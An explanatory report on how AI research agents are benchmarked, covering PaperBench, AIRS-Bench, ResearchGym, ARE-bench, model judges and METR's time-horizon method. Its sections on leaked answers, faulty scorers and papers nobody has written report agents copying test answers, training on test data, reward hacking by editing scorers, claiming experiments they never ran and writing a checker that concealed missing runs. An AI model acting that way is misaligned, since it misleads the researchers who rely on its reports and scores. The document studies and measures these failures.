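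PaperBench is much harder to complete because its tasks start from papers rather than finished code, so the agent has to do most of the building. In the same figures, it takes 12 hours and costs about $466. PaperBench divides 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference into 8,316 rubric items, more than 400 per paper. The rubric allows partial credit, so an agent that programs the method correctly but runs out of time for the last experiment still earns some of the score. Partial credit also makes an overall percentage harder to interpret. An agent could reach 50% by reproducing ten papers completely or by doing the easier half of the work on all twenty, and only the first would be much use to someone who wants to build on a paper. Rubric items that call for judgment also raise the difficulties of grading without an answer key.

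### Improving a working system

RE-Bench was released in 2024 by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. It has seven tasks in training and programming language models, each with a working solution to start from. Its main strength is its 71 human attempts, about ten per task, which are enough to show how much skilled people differ. Attempts have budgets of 8 to 32 hours and need far more GPU memory than ResearchGym's single chip provides.

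METR reports scores as a curve over time, which matters a good deal when people and agents compete, because the choice of a single time limit can decide who scores higher. A person who sees a piece of code for the first time has to read it before changing anything, while an agent may submit its first improvement within minutes. The agent could be ahead after two hours and behind after eight, if the person's early reading has helped and the agent has stopped finding improvements.

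Anthropic runs a smaller test of this kind whenever it releases a model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher "would need" four to eight hours to reach 4x, but that figure may be an estimate rather than a measurement.

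The 52x figure is less informative than it looks. Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. If the starting code is wasteful, the first few changes may bring large gains. A 52x speedup is also 13 times as large as a 4x one, but less than three times as large when counted in doublings (5.7 against 2). The human figure doesn't show how far a person would get in a week. The comparison between models is sounder because they all start from the same code and face the same checks, and it shows a very large improvement within a year. The task is also about as well-defined as research gets, with one number to improve and a program that rejects wrong solutions.

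FML-bench is broader, with 18 tasks from ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones). To compare scaffolds, Zou and colleagues gave all six of their agents the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same program for editing code. The agents differ only in how they decide what to try next. The most elaborate one, which keeps a tree of versions and can return to an earlier branch, came first with an average gain of 0.193. One of the simplest, which keeps a change only if it improves the result, scored 0.192.

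Zou and colleagues explain the near-tie by how often a small change helps. The simple strategy works quickly when many small changes bring a gain, but it gets stuck when most attempts fail, and in that case an agent that keeps several lines of work open does better. The team then built an agent that starts with the simple strategy and branches out once it stops making progress, and it beat the other six, including both leaders. FML-bench has two weaknesses as a measure of an intern. No person has worked under the same budget, so the only comparison is with the method already in the code. The scoring also counts every loss as 0, so an agent whose changes only added noise would still average slightly above zero, because its lucky gains would count and its unlucky losses wouldn't.

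### From idea to experiment

AIRS-Bench and ResearchGym come closer to testing the whole research cycle, in which the agent has to think of an approach, build it, test it and decide what to try next. For the first AIRS-Bench results, Lupidi and colleagues ran 14 combinations of model and scaffold at least ten times on each task. The models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, were modest or already old. The best combination had an average score of 0.40, and fewer than 60% of all attempts produced a valid submission. On four of the 20 tasks, at least one run beat the published record.

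One of those records was for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The published method adapted a single existing language model to the task and reached 90.5% accuracy. The agent adapted two models, trained a third, much simpler one to combine their answers, and reached 93.1%. This is competent work that some supervisors would be pleased to get from an intern, though combining models is a standard way to raise accuracy.

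*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores. With Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, and the same limit of 24 hours on one GPU, the agent averaged 0.684. The team then had the agent propose 15 possible changes at each step and a language model pick which one to run, based on earlier results. This raised the average to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could first test the candidates in five-minute pilot experiments. Both versions reached the old score in about 15 hours instead of 24. Running all 15 candidates every time and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so choosing with pilots achieved about 70% of the improvement possible from better choices at this step.

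In the worked example, an average of 0.729 would correspond to an accuracy of about 84.5%, where the published record is 90%. It doesn't mean the agent is 73% as good as a human researcher. The average rose considerably from 0.40 within one year, though part of the rise comes from better scaffolds and from a scoring method that keeps the agent from misleading itself.

ResearchGym has a harder standard, because the five papers had just won distinctions at their conferences and the agent is given the older methods and must beat them. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 three times on each task. It improved on the supplied methods in one run out of 15, and in that run it also beat the method published in the paper. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, which are mostly different data sets or settings on which to try the method. Progress levelled off after about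 nine hours. The agent persisted with weak hypotheses, managed its time badly and lost track of experiments running in parallel. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly erratic. Much stronger models have come out since, so a current agent would probably score higher.

### Leaked answers

An agent can score well because the model saw the solution in training or because the agent found it on the internet during the attempt. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their own agent on AIRS-Bench, with eight GPUs for about three days on each task, it beat the published record on 11 of the 20 tasks. They then read all the code behind the results and could vouch for only six.

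The other five cases ranged from copying the answers to gaining a mild advantage. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original data with the correct answers, built a table that matched each test question to its answer, and scored a perfect 1.0 against a record of 0.78. On a task about what pronouns refer to, it trained on examples from the test. On a programming task, it used a model that had probably been trained on the problems, and on two tasks involving sentences, it picked models that others had already trained for nearly the same job. Nobody had told the agent to cheat, but it was trying to raise its score and the answers were public.

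A perfect score where experts managed 0.78 is an obvious warning, but milder cases look like ordinary success until somebody reads the code. The pattern across tasks can help identify them. Five of the six clean results were predictions of molecular properties or ride-sharing demand, where the agent trained its models from scratch and had little to copy. Comparing tasks from before and after the end of a model's training data can also reveal leaks. ResearchGym uses papers from 2025 for this reason, although the protection weakens as developers train new models on newer text. Lupidi and colleagues called AIRS-Bench uncontaminated in February 2026, and the audit by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the benchmark, came out the next month.

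Hambardzumyan and colleagues also consider the argument that an agent should be free to use anything public. The argument has some merit, because an intern who finds a published solution saves the team several days, provided she says so. But if an agent can look up answers, its score doesn't show whether it could solve a problem that has no published solution.

There is no sharp line between help and leakage either. Foster and colleagues report that their agent reached a new record of 95.7% on a set of short mathematical word problems by taking a majority vote over ten answers from a ready-made 2024 language model. The audit had flagged a closely related model on the same task because its training data probably overlapped with the test. The same doubt applies to the new record, though perhaps less strongly.

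### Faulty tests and exploited scorers

Some tasks have graders that reject correct work, and others have no solution. Anthropic cites ambiguous problem statements and unsolvable questions as reasons why scores on many benchmarks level off below 100%. Every agent tends to fail a faulty task, including agents that do well on harder ones, and submitting the known solution usually confirms the fault.

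For an agent that works by trial and error, a scoring fault that inflates results is worse than one that lowers them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a case in which the agent wrote its own scoring code, and a bug in that code produced a perfect validation score whatever the data. No real improvement could then beat the false score, so the rest of the attempt was wasted.

Sometimes an agent raises its score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. It might return stored outputs instead of computing them, or edit the scoring program. The clearest sign is a gap between the score the agent can see and a hidden score for the same work. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested several versions of a research agent on writing fast GPU code. The reward hacking rate was 55% for the first version,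 32% for the last, and 39% for an agent their company had developed by hand over two years. Even the lowest of these rates is high enough to make the visible scores untrustworthy. Counting such attempts as successes would also inflate an agent's time horizon.

Garikaparthi and colleagues use a second agent to inspect each attempt after it ends. This inspector reads the logs and the history of file changes, and flags edits to the scoring code or suspiciously perfect numbers. They tested it by planting known tricks and adjusting its instructions until it caught them. It may well miss tricks they didn't plant, so somebody should still read the code behind any surprising result.

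### Scaffolds and lucky runs

A benchmark score depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget together, though it is usually cited under the model's name. In the first AIRS-Bench results, gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.16 with a single try and 0.40 in a scaffold that let it refine its best solution for 24 hours. The scaffold can also change which model scores higher. GPT-4o beat CWM, a programming model, by 0.31 to 0.29 in the scaffold that searches over many solutions, but CWM won by 0.30 to 0.18 in one that follows a single line of work.

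Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI had one agent spend eight days rewriting another agent's scaffold while the model inside it stayed the same. Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites raised the average grade on a set of research tasks, together taking it from 0.703 to 0.778. They had selected the rewrites by that same grade, so part of the gain could have been luck, but the final scaffold also did better than the original on four benchmarks not used in the selection. A company that tests its own model may have spent months on the scaffold, while an outsider may use whatever is freely available, so the two can honestly report quite different scores for the same model.

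More attempts also mean more chances of a lucky success. ResearchGym's one success in 15 runs is a rate of 6.7%. If only the best of the three runs on each task counted, the rate would be one task in five, or 20%. If all 15 runs had the same chance of success, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. The four records beaten in the first AIRS-Bench results are also best cases, since each task was attempted at least 140 times and one good run was enough.

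More runs would make the scores more reliable, but they take a lot of compute. Foster and colleagues ran each of the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks ten times, which takes 200 GPUs for a whole day. They estimate that a random run of the agent with pilot experiments beats a random run of the plain agent about 59% of the time, but the lower end of their 95% interval is 50.2%, barely above chance. Zou and colleagues ran each FML-bench task only three times, so the order of the two leading agents, which scored 0.193 and 0.192, could easily change in a repeat of the experiment.

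## Judging research that has no answer key

A program can compare an agent's accuracy with a published record, but researchers also ask for plans, diagnoses and reports, which have no stored answer. Running an agent's code does not always show whether the work is correct. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to repair broken training code for a method that matches photographs to three-dimensional scans. Training resumed in both, but in one the agent had also changed how the code measures the model's errors and how it decides which parts of a photograph and a scan overlap, so the code no longer trained the method in the reference paper. Somebody who only checked that training ran again would have accepted both repairs, and might later have reported results for the paper's method without having tested it.

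A report's conclusion can also go beyond its evidence. In another of Lin and colleagues' cases, an agent had to find out why a network-security model did badly on new data. It ran a limited test, found no difference, and blamed a single cause that the test couldn't establish. The code may have been flawless, and only a reader who knows what such a test can show would notice the mistake.

### Experts, rubrics and model judges

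Expert review is the usual way to judge research, but it is slow and inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an AI-written paper is good, and it is weaker still if the developer submitted many papers and reported only the successes.

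A rubric replaces one large judgment with many small questions, such as whether a paper reports the results of every training run. This makes grading more uniform, but a rubric can miss faults that nobody anticipated. Someone also has to write and apply the questions. For *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark of open scientific problems, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft the rubrics, and scientists then made 112 corrections to the rubrics and task descriptions.

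A model judge can apply a rubric quickly. Lee and colleagues' agents took 1,943 hours to produce 135 papers, and the grading took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes per paper. To check the judge, the team showed the scientists some of the papers without naming the models behind them, then split their comments into separate criticisms and looked for each one in the automatic grading. The judge agreed with all 41 comments on whether a paper had achieved its stated aim. The scientists also named 133 weaknesses they would raise as reviewers. The rubric covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with 83% of those it covered. For the 73 criticisms about scientific quality and impact, the two figures fell to 75% and 64%, so the automatic grading reproduced only 35 of them.

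One scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had rated the same discussion as substantive because it contained comparisons. This kind of error is probably common, since a model can easily confirm that a paper discusses earlier work but has more trouble telling whether the discussion supports the argument. The check also counts only how many of the experts' criticisms the judge shared, not how often the judge's own criticisms were unfounded, so a judge that flagged everything as a fault would score well.

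| Way of judging | Cost | Agreement with experts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | a few hours for a conference review, days for an in-depth one | two committees agreed on about three quarters of decisions | the verdict depends on who happens to read the paper |
| Rubric, applied by a model judge | experts' time once per task, then about half an hour per paper | 83% on the reviewers' criticisms that the rubric covered, 64% on those about quality | misses what nobody wrote down, and accepts form for substance |
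| Model judge with a general review form | from nothing to $60 per review | mostly rejected two papers that experts also rejected, but less firmly | lists fatal and trivial faults side by side |

Model judges can also grade the same work differently each time, and they can disagree with each other. Lee and colleagues had models grade 52 papers four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time to 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Lin and colleagues compared a DeepSeek judge with a Qwen judge on 9,874 yes-or-no questions. The two agreed on 92.8%, but the Qwen judge passed 88% of the items and the DeepSeek judge 82%. That difference matters a lot when one failed item fails the whole task.

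It is also a problem when a company's model grades the company's own work. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and had Claude suggest what to do instead. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, chose between the researcher's step and the suggested one. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestions won 64% of these comparisons. Anthropic warns that the comparison isn't fair, because it chose moments when the researcher had done badly. The judge may also have preferred suggestions that resembled its own, and a few human graders could have checked for this.

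### The original authors as referees

Kirgis and colleagues wanted expert graders who already knew the question thoroughly, and an answer that no agent could look up. In what they call a "shadow evaluation", they gave agents the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, and asked an author of each paper to review the agents' work on its question. One question was about the personas a language model can take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect that the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is suited to. The human authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

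The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional credit for GPUs, its own computer and access to the open internet. It could hand parts of the work to subagents (further agents that report back to it), one of which reviewed drafts using the NeurIPS form. People stepped in three times, but not to help with the research itself. They repaired a fault in the scaffold, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable version of the finished papers.

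The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. The human authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and close to their own early ideas. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents reported something false five times, and the main agent caught it each time. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

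Both authors nevertheless rejected the papers. David Africa gave the personas paper a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. He called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought the agent had chosen what to report after seeing the results. The paper's data set was small, and the traits it studied looked hand-picked. Viet Nguyen gave the paper on shifting data a 1 and objected to its main conclusion. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and inferred that no useful signal existed, which he described as "proof by example". Both men complained about the writing. Both papers also ran over the page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them unread.

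The logs show that the personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and, after small experiments, dropped them all within 14 hours. It did not change course again, although it had 110 hours left. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, switched to weaker ones, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

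The agents also made poor use of good advice. Over about fifteen rounds, their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later named. But it listed them among many minor points, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When an outside reviewing program recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave that too much weight. Since both papers were poor, it's impossible to tell whether the reviewing subagent recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

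Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the work on shifting data with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little to test the best one properly. It found a data set with a real shift, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. It still made no new contribution, ran experiments that were too small and delivered badly formatted figures. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the first results, but it covers only one of the two questions.

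Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had their own preferred solutions and knew that an AI system had written the papers, and the core team is openly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Such bias could turn a borderline paper into a rejection, but the complaints are so specific that it seems unlikely to explain scores of 1 and 2. Requiring the agents to produce a paper may have done some harm, because they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

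A paper for a top conference is also far more than most laboratories expect of an intern, and both questions were much more open than OpenAI's "well-defined research tasks", so the rejections don't contradict OpenAI's claim. They suggest that the person directing such an agent has to judge when an experiment is too small to support a conclusion or when a line of work needs a fresh start.

### Requests from the middle of a project

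The tasks in ARE-bench are closer to an intern's everyday work. Lin and colleagues recruited researchers who used agents in their own projects and collected the session records and project files. For each task, they picked a real request, often from around the middle of a session, such as fixing a failed experiment or adding a table to a paper. They restored the files to their state at that moment, including the outdated drafts and failed attempts. They then gave a new agent the files, the request and a summary of the earlier instructions that still applied, about ten on average.

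The benchmark has 75 of these tasks and 1,173 yes-or-no checklist items, which the agents can't see. The items cover what the researcher had asked for and what a competent colleague could have inferred at that point. They don't prescribe a method, so an agent can pass with a solution that differs from the original. While building the tasks, the team had people check failed items and revise unfair ones. Each of the seven tested models made three attempts per task, and the language model GLM-5.3 graded the final results.

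GPT-6.1-Sol did best, passing every item in 66.2% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 56.9%, and the other five models stayed below 40%. With partial credit, the scores are much higher and much closer together, at 92.7% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 90.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 79.7% for the weakest model. But partial credit can overstate how well an agent did. The repair that altered the method for matching photographs to scans passed 16 of its 20 items, or 80%, but was unusable for the intended experiment.

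The strict score can mislead in the other direction, because some of the missed items may have been easy to fix. Of GPT-6.1-Sol's 76 failed attempts, 47 missed only one or two items. The misses also cluster. A typical checklist has about 16 items, so if each had an independent 92.7% chance of success, only about 30% of attempts would pass completely, but more than twice as many did. This is fairly good news for a supervisor because most results need no correction, but she still has to find the ones that do.

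Most of the difficulty came from requirements that the request did not repeat. When Lin and colleagues counted only the stated deliverables and general good practice, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 all passed about 69% of the time. When they also counted earlier decisions and constraints found in the project's files, the scores fell to 40%, 32% and 28%, respectively. In one failed attempt, an agent adapted a document-search system and got it working, but let several data sets share one index when each should have had its own. A test on a single data set would not have revealed this error.

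Results also varied by stage of research. On average, the models fully met the requirements for preparing data and software in 86% of cases, for writing code in 71%, for designing experiments in 59%, and for carrying them out in 57%. This roughly fits what Owen's interviewees expected, that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, although running experiments turned out to be as hard as designing them. A single model judge assigned the grades, and Lin and colleagues have yet to compare it with independent human graders, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

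### Papers that nobody has written

Lee and colleagues gave agents a larger job. They recruited ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, who proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. About half the follow-ups had no single number to improve. In one, the agent had to work out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

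The scientists also wrote down what a successful follow-up would have to establish. The agents saw these conditions from the start, and they got the original paper with its code and data. They had no time limit, and the team restarted them up to five times if they stopped with work unfinished. A paper was valid only if it passed every rubric item on three matters:

- Integrity: the work contains no fabrication, and every number traces back to a recorded experiment.
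- Completeness: the agent has handed over all the required files and records.
- Sufficiency: the results meet the scientist's conditions.

None of the 135 papers from nine agents was valid, and 114 failed on integrity alone. In 90 cases the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Some of these failures came from careless checking. Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a program that checked for completeness against that schedule, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

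The all-or-nothing rule makes the result look a little worse than it is. In 128 papers, required files or records were missing or inadequate, though the fault could be as small as an undated plan. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, passed 97.8% of the integrity items and 83.6% of the others. With a 90% pass mark, it would have met the standard for integrity on 13 papers, for completeness on eight and for sufficiency on four. A supervisor might overlook a missing log but could hardly overlook an experiment that was never run, and 83 papers also missed the scientific targets.

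Honest reporting appears to be improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 failed the integrity check on all 15 papers, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed it on four and GPT-6 Astra on 11. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers, and Lee and colleagues' comparison with the scientists did not include any of those papers. Its grades may be somewhat biased towards its own work, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference.

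The failures of Claude Opus 4.8 seem to conflict with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that the same model reported its research honestly. Part of the explanation may be that Kirgis and colleagues looked for results that an agent had hidden or distorted to make a paper more convincing, whereas Lee and colleagues counted any serious mismatch between a paper and its records. Kirgis and colleagues had also instructed their main agent to double-check its subagents, and these checks caught several false reports.

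### Problems that come with a score

Anthropic has had much better results with agents on research problems whose outcome a program can measure. In April 2026 the company published an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from these labels. The problem is to train the stronger model so that it does nearly as well as it would with correct labels. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic calls the measure "performance gap recovered":

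gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the stronger model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. They worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, shared their findings on a forum and cost about $18,000. The agents proposed the ideas and designed the experiments themselves, and Wen and colleagues had expected some of the successful ideas to fail.

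The human figure is a weak baseline because two people working eight hours a day for a week would have had about 112 hours, and they kept to existing methods. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and got a score each time, which leaves room for lucky results. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 23% and 97%, especially as the best idea also worked on mathematics and programming data. Another of the agents' ideas worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the idea badly, but also say such ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents used to find them.

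In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with users who are wrong. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain the model, with about half an hour of training per attempt, and a separate program scored the results. The score on each benchmark was the percentage of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the new method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

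The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26%, for agreeing with users who are wrong, to 96%, for reward hacking. On all ten problems, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept their effect on models up to 4.7 times as large, although those models were still small by commercial standards. A monitoring system read the agents' code, and the team excluded 2.4% of 1,601 attempts for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

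For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best methods did better after an average of six hours of work. But the people couldn't see how their ideas performed or revise them, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods on each problem. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison mainly as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what they find. Starting the agents from the human ideas didn't improve their results, so people contributed little on these problems once the measure existed.

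| Project | What people supplied | Who or what graded | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | an open question | the papers' original authors | 2 out of 6 |
| Lee and colleagues | a direction, conditions for success, code and data | a model judge with the scientists' rubric | no valid paper among 135 |
| Lin and colleagues | a specific request within an existing project | a model judge with a hidden checklist | 66% of attempts fully correct |
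| Wen and colleagues | the problem, data, older methods and a score | a program | 97% of the gap recovered |
| Chen and colleagues | ten problems with several benchmarks each | programs, some of which use model judges | 26% to 96% of the gap closed |

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that wrote the two papers the original authors rejected, so a difference between models can't explain why one project went well and the other badly. The projects were judged by different standards, and raising a score is easier than writing a paper that experts admire, but the difference in feedback probably matters more. An agent with a reliable score can try 150 methods and keep the best without fully understanding why it works. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such score, so when an early experiment failed, they had to judge whether the idea was wrong or the experiment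 was too small.

Building the measure was a large part of the research. Chen and colleagues chose and tested three to five benchmarks for each problem, so that an agent couldn't succeed by adapting to one of them. They also kept a further benchmark hidden and disqualified any method that made the model worse at general tasks. Wen and colleagues built three data sets and tried to make them hard to exploit, but the agents still found shortcuts in two of them. On the mathematics questions, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct. On the programming questions, they grouped the solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were usually right. Both shortcuts raised the score without any learning from a weak teacher, so the team kept those two data sets for checking finished ideas and let the agents search only on the chat data.

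## Measuring task length and reliability

OpenAI's definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The best-known measure of whether an agent can manage such tasks is the time horizon, which METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an agent on them several times, and estimates how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

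The time horizon measures only how long a person would need for a task, though people often take it for the time an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go.

### Timing people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR defines length as the geometric mean of the successful professionals' times, which gives a single very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours,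 while the ordinary average is five.

Leaving out failed attempts makes a task look shorter, because an attempt abandoned after twelve hours isn't counted. But the contractors have never seen the project, so they are slower than someone who works on it every day. METR thinks its times are probably too long for that reason, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. That reading fits an intern better than OpenAI's "skilled researcher", who may already know the project.

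One task in METR's original collection took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, or nearly three eight-hour days. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes the task as writing code that matches payments made in different time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and few researchers would explain three days of work to an intern in that much detail.

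### From success rates to a horizon

METR runs an agent six times on each task. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to the relation between success and the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction in the brackets is 1 and p is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the usual form of a logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds of success is a straight line in log t:

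log(p / (1 − p)) = k × (log h − log t)

METR's figures of late 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, on its original suite of tasks, are enough to fix the curve. The 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so (289 / 27)^k = 4, and k is about 0.585. Three working days are 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes, so the predicted success rate is

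p = 1 / (1 + (1,440 / 289)^0.585) ≈ 0.28

The same calculation gives a prediction for any other length:

| Task length for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by only about 1.5, so a model that fails half the time on five-hour tasks still has a fair chance of completing a 24-hour task. For the same reason, requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon almost eleven times shorter. The 7-second horizon at 99% success is not a literal measure of what the model can do. METR publishes no 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

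The 28% is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. If k stays the same, the predicted success rate on a 24-hour task could be from 18% to 48%.

The shape of the curve is an assumption too. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post, finds no strong theoretical reason for a logistic curve. It cites an analysis in which the logistic curve predicted data left out of the fit at least as well as the alternatives did, but other reasonable curves gave substantially different horizons. Another post, *How to game the METR plot*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. It had failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

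Errors in the human completion times distort the curve further. If METR lists a four-hour task at ten hours, agents will succeed on it surprisingly often, and a strong model's 50% horizon will come out too high. If it lists a two-hour task at 20 minutes, the extra failures will lower the 80% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for such errors could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. Both corrections are very uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

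### Newer models and the shortage of long tasks

The Claude Opus 4.5 figures are old and only illustrate the method. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

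METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is second-hand and presumably refers to a 50% success rate. If so, and if a week means 40 hours, the formula gives a success rate of 57% on a three-day task with the k of Claude Opus 4.5, or about 63% with a k of 1. The best models of late 2026 would therefore probably complete three-day tasks like METR's more often than not.

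More precise measurements are hard to get because days-long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. Getting three people to finish a three-day task takes nine working days of professional labour, plus the time of anyone who fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

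A suite also has to include tasks that a model fails, or it can't put an upper limit on the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which explains much of its wide interval. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee adds that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be a statistical artifact.

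Even the choice of ordinary tasks affects the measured horizon. When METR moved from its original suite of 170 tasks to the suite of 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, but it attributes only a small part of the differences to that. Horizons from different suites are therefore hard to compare, even when both come from METR.

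### One model, from 11 to over 270 hours

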